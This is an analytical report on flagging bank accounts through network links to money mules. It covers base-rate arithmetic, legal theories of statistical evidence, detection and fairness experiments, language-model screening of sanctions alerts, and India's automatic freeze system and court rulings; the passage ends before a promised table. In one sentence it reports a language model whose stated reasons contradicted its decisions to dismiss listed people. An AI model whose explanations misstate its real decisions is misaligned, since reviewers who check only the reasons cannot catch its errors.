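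This multiplication works only if the new evidence is independent of the link. An alert about an unusual payment adds nothing if that payment created the link, nor does a risk score from a model that has already used the link. Suppose the alert would normally go off for 4 per cent of innocent accounts, but goes off for 20 per cent of M's innocent contacts because M paid them. The alert is then only four times as likely for a guilty contact as for an innocent one, and the probability of guilt for a first-degree contact is 31 per cent instead of 69 per cent.

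### When most accounts are near a mule

A large bank has many mules, and their circles of contacts add up. Suppose that a bank with a million accounts has 1,000 mules like M, and that everyone's contacts are random. The chance that a given account is two steps from at least one mule is

1 − (1 − 900/1,000,000)^1,000 ≈ 59 per cent

The same calculation gives about 3 per cent for one step and nearly 100 per cent for three.

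A bank learns very little about a customer from a two-step link to a mule if 59 per cent of its customers have one. Even if every guilty account had such a link, the link would make guilt only 1.7 times as likely, raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.17 per cent. The 1 per cent in the earlier example applied to the circle around a single mule. It cannot hold for all the circles combined, because 1 per cent of 590,000 accounts is 5,900, and at a base rate of one in 1,000 the bank has only 1,000 guilty accounts. If mules cluster, the same guilty accounts appear in many circles, while each circle adds mostly new innocent people.

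Friends and colleagues share many contacts, so fewer accounts lie within a few steps of a suspect than if contacts were random. Hubs such as supermarkets greatly increase the number. In the T-Finance dataset, the average account has 1,078 contacts and is within two steps of 24,480 accounts, or 62 per cent of the total. This is an extreme case, because few personal bank accounts have anywhere near that many contacts.

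Saturation also affects learned models. The graph neural network in *Partitioning Message Passing for Graph Fraud Detection* worked best when it used information from only one step away, and got worse with each layer the researchers added. They think two steps brought in so much of the graph that it obscured useful local detail. Sparser networks take more steps to saturate. *Towards Understanding Crypto Money Laundering in Web3* (2023) cites an average distance of 5.3 steps between addresses on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, so a rule that followed every link for six steps would reach a large part of the network from almost anywhere.

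### Evidence about a group and evidence about a person

A civil court usually needs only to find a claim more likely than not, and 69 per cent would seem to meet that standard. But many lawyers and philosophers think a probability is not enough if it comes only from the group a person belongs to.

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines a driver who breaks both legs after swerving to avoid a taxi. She couldn't see its colour, but six of the ten taxis in town that night belonged to Red Cab. The probability that Red Cab was responsible is 60 per cent, yet most people are uncomfortable with making it pay. Thomson suggests this is because the size of the fleet has no causal connection with the accident. Even a witness who wasn't very reliable would supply such a connection by reporting a red taxi, because the taxi's being red would explain why it looked red. Thomson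 argues that without such individual evidence, a jury that correctly blames Red Cab is just lucky.

The objection still allows some statistical evidence. Thomson accepts that hiring statistics can be individual evidence of discrimination, because an employer's intention to discriminate would explain both the statistics and a particular applicant's rejection.

By this test, a payment from M to a first-degree contact, B, can be individual evidence against B, though often weak, because a shared plan would explain the payment. It is harder to say this of D, who dealt only with B. If B pays M for a haircut and D later sells B a bicycle, D's guilt would not explain why B knows M. But if $5,000 passes from M to B to D within an hour, a shared plan would explain the whole chain. So D's distance from M matters much less than whether a shared plan would explain both payments.

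In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) put the distinction in terms of sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. In one of their examples, 1,000 people attend an event at a stadium but only ten have bought tickets. John is one of the 1,000, so there is a 99 per cent probability that he got in without paying. But a court that convicted him on this basis would also have convicted him if he had bought a ticket. Similarly, a bank that freezes the accounts of every second-degree contact of a fraudster would freeze Maria's whether or not she was honest.

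Enoch and colleagues do not think courts should care about sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose a legal system for their children to live under. One system convicts only when the court knows the defendant is guilty, and the other is less philosophically respectable but convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the second, and regard any other choice as a fetish about knowledge. A later paper, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, takes this charge further.

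Their own objection to statistical evidence, adapted from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico, is about incentives. If John knows that the court will convict him because of what the rest of the crowd did, he has no reason to buy a ticket. The argument applies well to second-degree contacts. Maria can't protect herself by being honest, and although she could be wary of Daniel, she can't know whom he deals with. Her only protection is to serve fewer customers. The argument is weaker if the bank also requires evidence of Maria's own conduct, because then her honesty makes a difference.

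Other philosophers defend the use of bare statistics in some cases. Ross argues that refusing to act on them can be a serious injustice to the victim when someone in a group clearly caused the harm but nobody can tell who. Ross draws on lawsuits over pharmaceutical and industrial negligence. A bank could make a similar argument about the pensioner who lost $8,000. But most of the 900 people two steps from a mule have caused no harm and hold none of the pensioner's money, so freezing their accounts would do little to help.

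### Whether a brief hold needs the same evidence

In *Scales v. United States* (1961), a case about membership of the Communist Party, the US Supreme Court stated that guilt is personal. A person could be punished for a relationship to other people's crimes only if that relationship was substantial enough. The Court upheld Scales's conviction because he was an active member who knew of the party's illegal aims and shared them. Gardiner explains in *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence* that in criminal trials the state must also prove every element of the offence, while the defendant need not prove anything. A bank that freezes an account until the customer explains a payment puts the burden of proof on the customer.

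The usual reply is that a hold is a precaution, not a finding of guilt. People often take precautions based on statistics alone. Enoch and colleagues give the example of avoiding sandwiches from a deli with a doubtful record, and suggest that statistical evidence may not seem suspect when the aim is to prevent harm.

American courts have been stricter about this with the police. Berman (2020), in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, imagines a computer model, known to be 80 per cent accurate, which predicts that a particular car is carrying drugs. Berman writes that when people rather than computers produced such statistical evidence, courts consistently found it not individualised enough to meet even the most permissive legal standards. Like a hold, a car search is brief and isn't a finding of guilt, so these two features alone can't justify a hold. However, the constitutional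 limits on searches apply to the state and generally don't bind a private bank acting on its own initiative.

A better defence of holds treats the money separately from the person. If the records show that Maria's $5,500 came from the theft, they are individual evidence about that money. This evidence is also sensitive, because if Daniel had paid her from his wages, an accurate trace would probably not have led to her. The bank then has a reason to hold the $5,500 while someone works out who should have it. But the trace is not evidence that Maria is dishonest, and it gives the bank no reason to freeze the other $34,500 in her account.

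The length of the hold matters too. Thomson argues that the more people would lose by relying on a false claim, compared with ignoring a true one, the surer someone must be before inviting them to rely on it. If the bank holds $5,500 for a day while it telephones Maria, a mistake does her little harm, but the pensioner could lose everything if the bank waits to act. If the bank freezes her whole balance for a month, she may be unable to pay her staff. A 17 per cent probability of guilt might justify the one-day hold but come nowhere near justifying the month-long freeze.

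A link alone also becomes a weaker reason for a freeze as time passes. On the first day, it may be the only evidence the bank has. After a month, the bank has had time to examine Maria's invoices and ask Daniel about the van. If it has still found nothing else against her, the case for the freeze is weaker than when it began. Under sanctions, a freeze can last for years, and European courts have had to decide whether a family tie is enough to justify one.

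## Experiments on detection, error and fairness

The alert-ranking system of 2021, described in the first section, removed 80 per cent of a real bank's false alerts and kept over 90 per cent of the true ones. If the bank's rules raised 1,000 alerts, 970 of them false, the model would leave 194 false alerts and 27 true ones, so about seven in eight of the remaining alerts would still be false. A system that only ranks alerts also can't find anyone the rules missed. Most of the newer experiments test models that identify suspicious accounts or payments directly.

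### Detection scores

Many of these experiments report an F1 score. It combines precision with recall, which is the share of guilty accounts that the system finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect system has an F1 score of 1. Systems with the same score can flag very different numbers of innocent accounts. If a bank has 100 guilty accounts, a system with 90 per cent recall and 30 per cent precision flags 90 of them along with 210 innocent accounts. A system with 30 per cent recall and 90 per cent precision flags 30 guilty accounts and about three innocent ones. Both have an F1 score of 0.45.

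The graph model that Ahmad and Deodhar tested on Indian mule accounts had an F1 of 0.87. The data came from the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub (RBIH), which belongs to India's central bank. To avoid revealing the answer to the model, the researchers used only data up to the day before a mule was flagged and deleted fields such as freeze dates.

A second graph model, RelGNN, was better than the first at ranking accounts from most to least suspicious. But at a cut-off chosen in advance on other accounts, it found only 295 mules, compared with 337 for the first model, and raised 76 false alarms instead of 68. Its cut-off was so close to the top of the scale that a small shift in scores made it miss many mules. A bank that chose its model by ranking quality alone could catch fewer mules and flag more innocent people.

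Lim and colleagues measured how many suspicious cases a bank would find if its analysts could check only a fixed number of alerts. On their real interbank network, the first 100 alerts from their model, TRACK, included 3.5 per cent of the suspicious cases in the test period, and the first 1,000 included 27 per cent. The test period had 2,723 suspicious cases, so about 95 of the first 100 alerts and about 740 of the first 1,000 were correct. The "suspicious" label again applied to both parties to a flagged payment, innocent or not.

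TRACK can also show an analyst which payments to look at. In 84 per cent of suspicious cases on the interbank network, the payment it ranked highest had been flagged, compared with 46 per cent for a random choice. This could help an innocent customer, since one payment is easier to explain than a risk score.

### Pooling data across banks

Launderers often move money through several banks, each of which sees only part of the chain. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, has run two experiments to test whether pooling payment data helps detect laundering.

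The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) compared fixed rules with four machine-learning models on synthetic payment data. It tested each on data from one bank, a whole country, or several countries. Rules applied within single banks found at most 25 per cent of the launderers. Machine-learning models also limited to single-bank data found more than twice as many, and a graph neural network using data from several countries found about 80 per cent.

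Most of the models trained on labelled cases produced about 40 per cent fewer false positives than rules applied at single banks when they used one bank's data, and about 75 per cent fewer when they used a whole country's. More than half of the larger reduction therefore came from replacing the rules, which a bank could do without sharing any data.

*Project Hertha*, run by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, made a harder comparison because the banks already had machine-learning models and knew much more about their customers than the payment system did. The synthetic data covered 1.8 million accounts, 308 million transactions and 2,000 laundering schemes. Each system flagged the 1 per cent of accounts it scored as riskiest.

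| System | Illicit accounts found | Found when the type of scheme was new |
|---|---|---|
| Payment system alone | 39% | 31% |
| Banks alone | 44% | 33% |
| Banks using the payment system's scores | 49% | 41% |

Pooling still helped, especially with unfamiliar schemes, but much less than one might expect from Aurora. If 1 per cent of the test accounts were illicit, as in the training data, the best system's precision was also 49 per cent, meaning that about half of the customers it flagged were innocent.

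The share of flagged accounts that are legitimate depends heavily on how many accounts a system flags. When the payment system flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5 per cent of them were legitimate. When it flagged enough to catch 51 per cent of the illicit accounts, 73 per cent of those flagged were legitimate. Models that looked for unusual behaviour without learning from past cases did far worse, finding 6 per cent of the illicit accounts with false positives of 92 to 95 per cent.

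Hertha also tested how banks should use an outside score. Relying on it completely gave worse results than ignoring it. The best results came when each bank's own model learned from past investigations in which cases the outside score was useful. This is a reason not to let a network score alone trigger a restriction.

### Separating country from behaviour

Even an accurate model may flag people from some countries more than others. Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, tried to measure how much of this difference comes from the country itself and how much from the way people use their accounts. They used a synthetic dataset from IBM with 5,078,345 transactions over 18 days, about 0.1 per cent of which were laundering.

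The researchers had to infer each account's country from the name of its bank or, if that failed, from the currency the bank used most in outgoing payments. They also gave each account an activity score that rises with the number and value of its transactions. The countries are only labels in a simulation, so the results do not describe real people from those countries.

They then trained three models, XGBoost, GIN and PNA, with and without the added features. XGBoost uses decision trees to score each payment from a list of its features. GIN and PNA are graph neural networks that differ in how they combine information from neighbouring accounts.

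| Model | Features | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Basic | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| XGBoost | With country and activity | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| GIN | Basic | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| GIN | With country and activity | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| PNA | Basic | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| PNA | With country and activity | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

GIN improved most with the added features, going from almost six false flags for each correct one to fewer than two. This helps innocent customers as a group, but some of them may now receive a larger share of the remaining false flags.

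To check this, the researchers compared each country with the United States, which had the most transactions. Country can affect a flag directly, if the model responds to the label. It can also have an indirect effect, if people in different countries use their accounts differently and the model responds to that. The two effects are

direct effect = flag rate with X's label and US activity − flag rate with US label and US activity

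indirect effect = flag rate with X's label and X's activity − flag rate with X's label and US activity

where X is the other country. Suppose a model flags ten in every 10,000 transactions with the US label and US activity. It flags 14 when only the label changes and 17 when the activity changes too. The direct effect is then four flags and the indirect effect three. Multerer and colleagues divide both by the US rate, which gives 0.4 and 0.3. Nobody can observe how the same customer would have behaved in another country, so they used a separate model to predict it.

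The table shows the results for the 21 countries that had over 30,000 transactions, not counting the United States.

| Model | Median direct effect | Range of direct effects | Median indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | −0.01 | −0.53 to 0.43 | 0.51 |
| GIN | −0.14 | −0.79 to 5.90 | −0.14 |
| PNA | 0.09 | −0.14 to 0.46 | −0.15 |

For a typical country, the label barely changed how many flags XGBoost raised, but activity increased the number by about 50 per cent. The US accounts were by far the most active in the data, so XGBoost probably flags less active accounts more readily.

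GIN relied most on the country label. Switching the label from the United States to France, with activity unchanged, made GIN flag 2.7 times as many transactions, even though laundering was equally common in both countries. The indirect effect almost cancelled this out, so comparing total effects would have hidden most of it. With the Saudi label, GIN flagged 6.9 times as many. Laundering was more common there in the simulation, at 0.45 per cent of transactions compared with 0.10 per cent, but more than 99 per cent of the Saudi transactions were innocent.

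PNA, the most accurate model, depended much less on country, but its largest direct effect was still a 46 per cent increase in flags.

Multerer and colleagues see a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because the model that gained most from the new features also relied most on country. Three models are weak evidence for this, and the most accurate of them was not the least fair. The researchers also added country and activity at the same time, so GIN's improvement may have come largely from activity. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.68 on the same IBM transactions without using country. Its best model passes information both ways along each payment. The two teams prepared the data differently, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a bank with a model like GIN might do better to change the model's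 design than to add country.

The fairness of indirect effects is also debatable. The paper treats them as potentially acceptable because activity is a legitimate sign of risk. But people's circumstances shape how they use their accounts. The researchers point out that international students often have new accounts and cross-border payments, a combination that can get them flagged even though they have done nothing wrong.

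The researchers copied the transaction graph and changed the country label on all accounts from a given country. To keep the computation manageable, they left each account's contacts unchanged, which is the test's main limitation for studying guilt by association. A fuller test would also need a model of whom each person would have dealt with in another country.

Suppose an immigrant is linked to a suspect because both belong to a small community whose members lend each other money. Changing her country label doesn't remove that link, so the test would not count the link's influence as an effect of her country. The small effects measured for PNA are therefore only partly reassuring, because PNA did well even without the country and activity features and so must get much of its information from the links.

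### Language models that check names

Sanctions screening usually relies on fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two pieces of text are. This method can fail when a listed company appears under an abbreviation, because an unrelated company's name may look more like the listed name. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Allen and Hatfield (2025) asked language models to rate how likely two names or addresses were to match. The larger models produced 92 per cent fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11 per cent more true matches.

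The test was easier than real screening in two ways. Half of the pairs were true matches, while almost all alerts at a bank are false. The 260 names and 429 addresses also belonged to organisations in ten Western countries. Allen and Hatfield left out personal names because many on the US list are phonetic transliterations, and the most common languages on it include Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. The study therefore provides little evidence about the people whom name matching is most likely to mistake for someone on the list.

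*OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) uses actual sanctions records and reports an F1 of up to 0.99 for language models, compared with 0.91 for an older rule-based matcher. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) reports that the remaining errors were concentrated in names transliterated between scripts and in small discrepancies such as a date off by one.

Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, tested the screening of personal names on 12,200 synthetic customers. Of these, 1,200 were people on the British or EU sanctions lists, some with Turkish spellings or slightly wrong birth dates. The other 11,000 were innocent, including namesakes with different birth dates and people with a listed person's birth date and a similar surname. Fuzzy matching raised the alerts. Three language models that a bank can run on its own computers then used a written policy to decide which alerts to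 dismiss and which to escalate to an investigator. For comparison, a simple rule dismissed an alert only if the birth dates conflicted.

| Method | Innocent customers escalated, out of 1,653 with alerts | Listed people wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Birth-date rule | 298 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 206 | 1.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 86 | 2.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7 | 1.6% |

The models cleared so many innocent customers because they distinguished different surnames from variant spellings, whereas the birth-date rule escalated everyone who shared a listed person's birth date.

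Huyut had registered the hypotheses and tests in advance, and at first the models passed the safety test. But the rule had also missed some listed people, which should have been impossible. Huyut traced this to 21 customers whose birth dates the data generator had changed too much. The table leaves them out, and without them no model could be shown to stay within the preset margin of two percentage points from the rule. Larger models, or models allowed to reason before answering, might do better.

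The models' stated reasons did not always match their decisions. In 17 of the 24 cases where Qwen dismissed a listed person, its own assessment of the name and birth date warranted escalation. A reviewer who checked only the stated reasons would have missed these errors.

The fuzzy matching that ran before the language models made larger errors. It found every listed person who used their exact name but only 69 per cent of those with Arabic names in Turkish spelling. Huyut suggests using a fixed rule to compare the dates and a language model to judge only the names, but did not test this combination.

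### Language models that review alerts

Money-laundering alerts are harder to review because there is no list to check the customer against. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system that gives a language model the alert, the customer's records and the bank's policies. The model must cite a record for each important claim and give the evidence for and against its conclusion. The system then changes a fact, for example by removing a link to a high-risk counterparty, and checks whether the recommendation and the reasons change accordingly.

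On synthetic data, this system had an F1 of 0.62 for deciding which alerts to escalate, higher than fixed rules or a language model without the checks. It scored 0.76 out of 1 on responding properly to changed facts. Removing a link helps check for guilt by association because it shows whether the case against a customer depends on that link. If it does, an analyst knows to look for evidence of the customer's own conduct.

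In *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Shahbazi and colleagues used a standard explanation tool to find the payments that most influenced their graph model, then compared these with the laundering patterns built into the IBM data. On average, the payments found in both sets made up 21 per cent of all the payments in either set. This was far better than the 1 per cent for a random choice, but an analyst relying on the tool would still get a poor picture of the scheme.

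*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports a live trial in which three analysts spent a month reviewing alerts about suspected money mules, with explanations written by a language model. The share of alerts that proved worthwhile rose from 61 per cent under the old rules to over 89 per cent. The detection model probably accounts for most of the improvement, since the language model only explained its alerts. The explanations may also have raised the share by persuading analysts that weak alerts were sound.

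The analysts said the explanations reduced the mental effort of reviewing alerts. They also thought the explanations could help with customers who showed warning signs but had not yet made any harmful transactions. The bank could watch these customers for a few weeks instead of dismissing the alert. For an innocent customer, this is much better than a freeze, as long as the bank then stops watching.

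### What the test data leave out

Researchers know who is guilty in synthetic data because they created the simulated criminals, but they also decided how easy those criminals would be to find. The average precision of Lim and colleagues' model was 0.998 on one simulation of bank payments and 0.467 on another, compared with 0.672 on the real interbank network. FraudGT, a competing model, came second on the harder simulation and last on the easier one. A high score on a single simulation is therefore weak evidence that a model will work at a bank or that it is better than other models.

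The social ties in synthetic data are invented too. For Hertha, the BIS Innovation Hub first generated a payment history for each customer. A separate simulation then added laundering schemes, based partly on expert advice, and ensured that every payment had both a sender and a recipient. This process doesn't ensure that a mule has a realistic number of innocent relatives, flatmates and customers. The data also contain no business accounts, so they can't show how often a system would flag a shop like Maria's. After Aurora, the Hub concluded that trials with real data were essential.

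Real data contain real relatives and customers, but the labels come from earlier investigations and have the problems already described. Some of the people Ahmad and Deodhar counted as false alarms may be mules whom nobody had caught, and they acknowledge that their test cannot measure this.

Experiments also rarely report errors by distance from a known offender. Ahmad and Deodhar's model wrongly flagged 68 of 13,737 accounts, or 0.5 per cent. If 500 of these accounts shared an address with a mule, and 40 of the 68 false alarms were among them, the error rate would be 8 per cent for that group and 0.2 per cent for the other accounts. The figures of 500 and 40 are invented, but researchers could calculate the real ones from the same data.

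Finally, these experiments stop at the flag or the analyst's verdict, so none of them counts wrongful restrictions.

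## Automatic money-trail freezes in India and Thailand

India holds money in real accounts because of links like Maria's, mainly using a tracing rule rather than a learned model. The Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, part of the Home Ministry, runs the Citizen Financial Cyber Fraud Reporting and Management System (CFCFRMS), which connects police forces, banks and payment firms on one platform.

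### How the trail works

A victim reports the fraud through a helpline or the National Cyber Crime Reporting Portal. The victim's bank identifies the account that received the money, called layer 1. The bank holding that account places a hold, which Indian banks call a lien, on any of the money still there. If some has moved on, the request goes to the next bank, which does the same at layer 2. This continues until the banks have held the money or it has left the banking system, for instance as cash.

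In the earlier example, the fraudster's account would be layer 1, Daniel's layer 2 and Maria's layer 3.

The layer number does not show how far an account is from the last guilty person. Launderers often send money through several mules before spending it, so the first honest recipient may be at layer 2 or layer 7. Once the money reaches an honest person, later transfers are mostly ordinary spending, such as rent, wages and groceries, but they look the same in the trail as transfers between mules.

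Suspicion of first-layer accounts usually has a better basis. India's Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI) has been investigating "digital arrest" scams, in which callers pose as police and frighten people into sending money. In one investigation it identified 238 victims and 67 first-layer accounts, an average of between three and four victims per account, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court issues directions to curb digital arrest scams*. When several strangers report being defrauded into paying the same account, there is good reason to suspect its holder, who may still be an unwitting mule.

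As stolen money moves down the chain, it spreads across more accounts in smaller sums. Suppose a thief takes 100,000 rupees (Rs) and every account in the chain splits what it receives equally between two others. By layer 10, the money is in 512 accounts, with about Rs 195 in each. If each account also contains Rs 50,000 of the holder's own money and the banks freeze the accounts completely, they lock up over Rs 25 million of the holders' money to secure the stolen Rs 100,000.

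Indian banks did act like this. Kushwaha (2026), in *Problem With CFCFRMS*, writes that a disputed sum of as little as Rs 10 routinely led to a freeze on an entire account holding lakhs of rupees. (A lakh is 100,000 and a crore is 10 million.)

### The architects in Kochi

Kushwaha, a Delhi-based advocate, describes the case of an architecture firm in Kochi, in southern India. The firm's bank placed a hold on over Rs 13.5 lakh in two of its accounts without warning. The bank said only that the cyber police in Mumbai had ordered the hold after a man from Gujarat complained of fraud. It gave the firm the investigating officer's contact details but refused to share the order. The officer's station did not answer calls or emails, and a freedom of information request produced nothing for months.

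It eventually turned out that CFCFRMS had marked the accounts automatically because of transactions at layers 9 and 10 of the trail. One was an advance from a genuine client. The other was a transfer from the firm's own account, so the firm had apparently added a layer to the trail by moving its money.

This is the firm's side of the story, told by the lawyer it called for help. But the layer numbers alone are enough to show how little the firm could have done to protect itself. At layer 9, the money had already passed through eight other accounts. An architect can check that a client is real and wants a building, but not who paid the client's customers or where those payers got the money.

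The case also involved three states, with the complainant from Gujarat, the police in Maharashtra and the firm in Kerala. Kushwaha considers this geographic split the most serious problem in litigation, because the magistrate who can release the money often sits where the victim complained, not where the account holder lives.

Kushwaha claims that thousands of people with no connection to a crime have their accounts frozen every day. This is a practitioner's impression, not backed by data, but the Allahabad High Court has described itself as "flooded" with petitions to unfreeze accounts, according to *Allahabad High Court Directs Banks To Follow MHA SOP For Frozen Accounts* (Upadhyay, 2026).

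### The case for speed

Stolen money can leave an account within minutes. If each mule passes it on after ten minutes, it reaches the tenth account in an hour and a half. A bank that telephoned every account holder before placing a hold would never catch up with the money, and neither would a police officer who had to write to each bank in turn. Any system meant to recover the money therefore has to place holds before investigating.

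According to the Home Ministry, victims had reported losses of Rs 52,969 crore by November 2025, and the system had held Rs 7,647 crore, or about 14 per cent. Much of the held money would probably have disappeared without automatic tracing. But only Rs 167 crore had gone back to victims, about 2 per cent of the money held and 0.3 per cent of the money reported lost.

So the system was much better at stopping money than at working out whose it was. The need for speed justifies placing a hold without a hearing, but Kushwaha writes that the urgency ends as soon as the money is under lien. It therefore doesn't justify holding the money in the account for months, which helps neither the victim nor an innocent account holder.

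The ministry's figures also omit how many of the people whose money the system froze had taken part in a fraud, which is the most important number for assessing guilt by association. The amount frozen measures success only if most of it came from the theft and the account holder has no better claim to it than the victim.

Bar and Bench reports that digital arrest complaints have since fallen, from 123,672 in 2024 to 58,249 in 2025 and 16,377 in the first half of 2026. Faster holds may have contributed by making the scam less profitable. But the authorities were also acting against misused SIM cards and investigating organised networks, so the fall can't be attributed to the holds alone.

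### The procedure of January 2026

On 2 January 2026, the Home Ministry issued a standard operating procedure for the system. Its most important change is that any lien the police request should cover only the disputed sum, and freezing a whole account should be the exception.

The procedure also gives account holders a way to complain. Before 2026, their only remedy was to go to court. According to Upadhyay, the account holder now goes to the bank, which checks the customer and, where appropriate, submits the grievance to a central module within seven days. The investigating officer considers it, a district grievance officer can review the result, and the account holder can appeal to a state officer. Kushwaha adds that a complaint moves up automatically if nobody responds within 15 days. Even if everyone keeps to the timetable, about three weeks may pass before a more senior officer looks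 at the case.

Banks must lift a hold after 90 days if no court has ordered them to keep it. Kushwaha, a specialist lawyer, reads this limit as applying only to frauds below Rs 50,000 and complains that larger sums can stay blocked for years while an investigation remains open. The procedure's text does not tie the 90 days to that threshold, so the limit should also protect the architects, but a cautious bank may well read the rule as narrowly as Kushwaha does.

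A victim can get a refund without a court order if the amount held is below the Rs 50,000 threshold. According to Free Press Journal, the authorities apply the threshold to each bank account, not to the whole fraud. If a victim's Rs 120,000 is held in three accounts with Rs 40,000 in each, a police report is enough. If a single account holds more than Rs 50,000 of the victim's money, the victim must first register a formal criminal complaint, known as a first information report (FIR).

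This helps victims, who would otherwise spend more on lawyers than they could recover. But it can disadvantage innocent recipients, because the money is split into smaller amounts as it moves, and the amounts furthest from the thief are the most likely to fall under the threshold. A shopkeeper at layer 6 who handed over goods worth Rs 20,000 has a serious claim to keep the payment, but the money can be refunded without a judge considering that claim. The shopkeeper can use the grievance route if they find out about the hold in time.

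Many don't find out in time. Kushwaha's other complaints are mostly about communication:

- The procedure does not require anyone to notify account holders, who usually discover a hold when a payment fails.
- Banks send unintelligible text messages, and branches often can't or won't identify the authority that ordered the hold.
- The procedure is an administrative instruction without the force of a statute. When a police force in another state sends an old-style order that names no sum, banks have tended to obey it.

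By May 2026, Kushwaha's impression was that compliance was improving but uneven.

### What the courts have added

Some courts had been limiting holds to the disputed sum before the ministry did. In Kerala High Court's *Ansar V vs Union Of India* (2026), a man from Palakkad challenged a freeze on his account. Police in Bengaluru were investigating the case, in which he was not an accused. The bank confirmed that it had frozen the account in response to a police request for a lien of Rs 1,400. On 25 March, the court ordered the bank to let him use the account and to limit the hold to that amount. It relied on its own earlier decisions, including one reported in 2024, and noted that it had been "consistently issuing" such directions.

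A man still had to go to court over Rs 1,400, which shows how slowly a series of rulings can change what banks do. The bank had received a request about one payment and froze everything. Banks have little reason to freeze less if they expect trouble only for releasing too much.

The judgment gives the usual direction, but it applies only as long as the bank itself doesn't suspect the account of being used for cybercrime or as a mule account. Earlier orders left the held money at the disposal of a magistrate, whereas this one leaves it to the ministry's procedure. The man got his account back, but he had to start again with the grievance mechanism to seek the Rs 1,400.

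The Allahabad High Court went further in two rulings. In one, a February 2026 case brought by a business called Khalsa Medical Store, it held that the police may require a lien on a specific amount but may not ask a bank to block an entire account. The officer must state the amount, or the notice is illegal, and must also give the bank the details of the case and inform a magistrate.

In August, the court applied this to Ritesh Yadav, who supplies construction material on commission. Yadav first noticed a lien on one bank account, and the freeze later spread to accounts at other banks, including Bandhan Bank, ICICI Bank and Axis Bank. Yadav could no longer pay suppliers or receive money from customers. Yadav eventually learned that the Bandhan Bank account had received Rs 36,000 linked to a disputed transaction, and that police in Karnataka had ordered a freeze. Upadhyay mentions no disputed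 payment into any of the other accounts, which seem to have been frozen because they had the same owner.

Yadav offered to leave the Rs 36,000 under lien, and the court limited the lien to that amount. It found no indication that the rest of the money was connected with an offence, and ruled that the police have no "unfettered power" to bring a person's financial life to a standstill. The order separates the money from the person, and the same separation makes a brief hold defensible.

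The court also told banks in its territory to display the grievance procedure in their branches and on their websites so that people would know it exists.

The Supreme Court took up the matter in a case about digital arrest scams that it had opened on its own initiative in 2025. On 4 August 2026, it told all states and police forces to quickly implement the ministry's grievance and refund systems. It also asked the high courts to make sure judges knew about them. People with frozen accounts should ordinarily try the grievance system first, but they can still go to court, according to The Hitavada's *SC issues directions against cyber scams* (2026).

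By then, the grievance portal covered 123,590 branches of 69 banks. Victims had received refunds in 36,290 cases, worth Rs 18.05 crore, or about Rs 5,000 each. These are presumably refunds through the new system alone, since the total restored by November 2025 was already much higher. The figures do not show how many account holders complained or got their money back. The court noticed this gap and asked for the next report to include the number of grievances registered and resolved, by state and by bank. Those numbers would be the first official evidence of how often people contest a hold, although they would exclude anyone who gave up or never learned of the procedure.

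The court's latest order, of 30 November, requires banks to pay victims within 48 hours of a refund order or record specific reasons for the delay, according to *Digital arrest scams* (Mohanty, 2026). The order sets no similar deadline for investigating whether a hold was a mistake. The court also asked the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, to consider strengthening its proposals on banks' liability for fraud, and stressed that banks are accountable for failing to detect suspicious transactions.

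More liability should make banks more careful with scams, but it will also make them quicker to restrict accounts. It raises *F*, the penalty a bank expects for keeping a guilty customer, in the formula from the first section. If *F* doubles from $20,000 to $40,000 and nothing else changes, the probability of guilt above which closing an account saves the bank money falls from about 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Liability for wrongful holds would make banks slower to restrict accounts, but the order, as Mohanty reports it, includes none.

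### When banks act on their own suspicion

All of these cases began with a police request that followed a money trail. A bank that acts on its own suspicion of a customer is in a different legal position. In September 2026, the Calcutta High Court ordered the State Bank of India to unfreeze a businessman's current account (Das, 2026, *'Money Mule' Suspicion Cannot Justify Account Freeze*). The RBI had told banks in its guidelines to monitor mule accounts, but the court found that the guidelines did not specifically authorise banks to freeze an account on mere suspicion.

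RBI was already preparing rules that would fill this gap. The Supreme Court had given it four weeks from 4 August to write a procedure for mule accounts. Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026) describes the draft, which followed in September. A bank would have to immediately hold any payment of Rs 1,000 or more that its monitoring system, which may use machine learning, flags as a suspected mule transaction. Indicators include a payment that is unusual for the customer or linked to an account already reported as fraudulent or as a mule.

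The second indicator writes guilt by network association into a rule, since it seems to require nothing unusual in the customer's own behaviour. It is also where learned models could enter a system that has so far relied on tracing. RBI lists the ministry's complaint procedure separately from MuleHunter.AI, a tool for detecting mule accounts that its Innovation Hub built in 2024. But in May 2026 the Hub signed a data-sharing agreement with the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, which runs the tracing system. If accounts held at layer 9 are labelled as mules in the training data, the model will learn to flag people like the architects.

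The draft contains a feedback loop like the one described earlier. If a customer's explanation does not satisfy the bank, the bank reports the matter to the police through CFCFRMS. Depending on how banks interpret "reported", the customer's account may then count as a reported account, and the next person to deal with that customer can be flagged for the link.

In other respects, the draft treats account holders better than the ministry's procedure does. The table compares the two.

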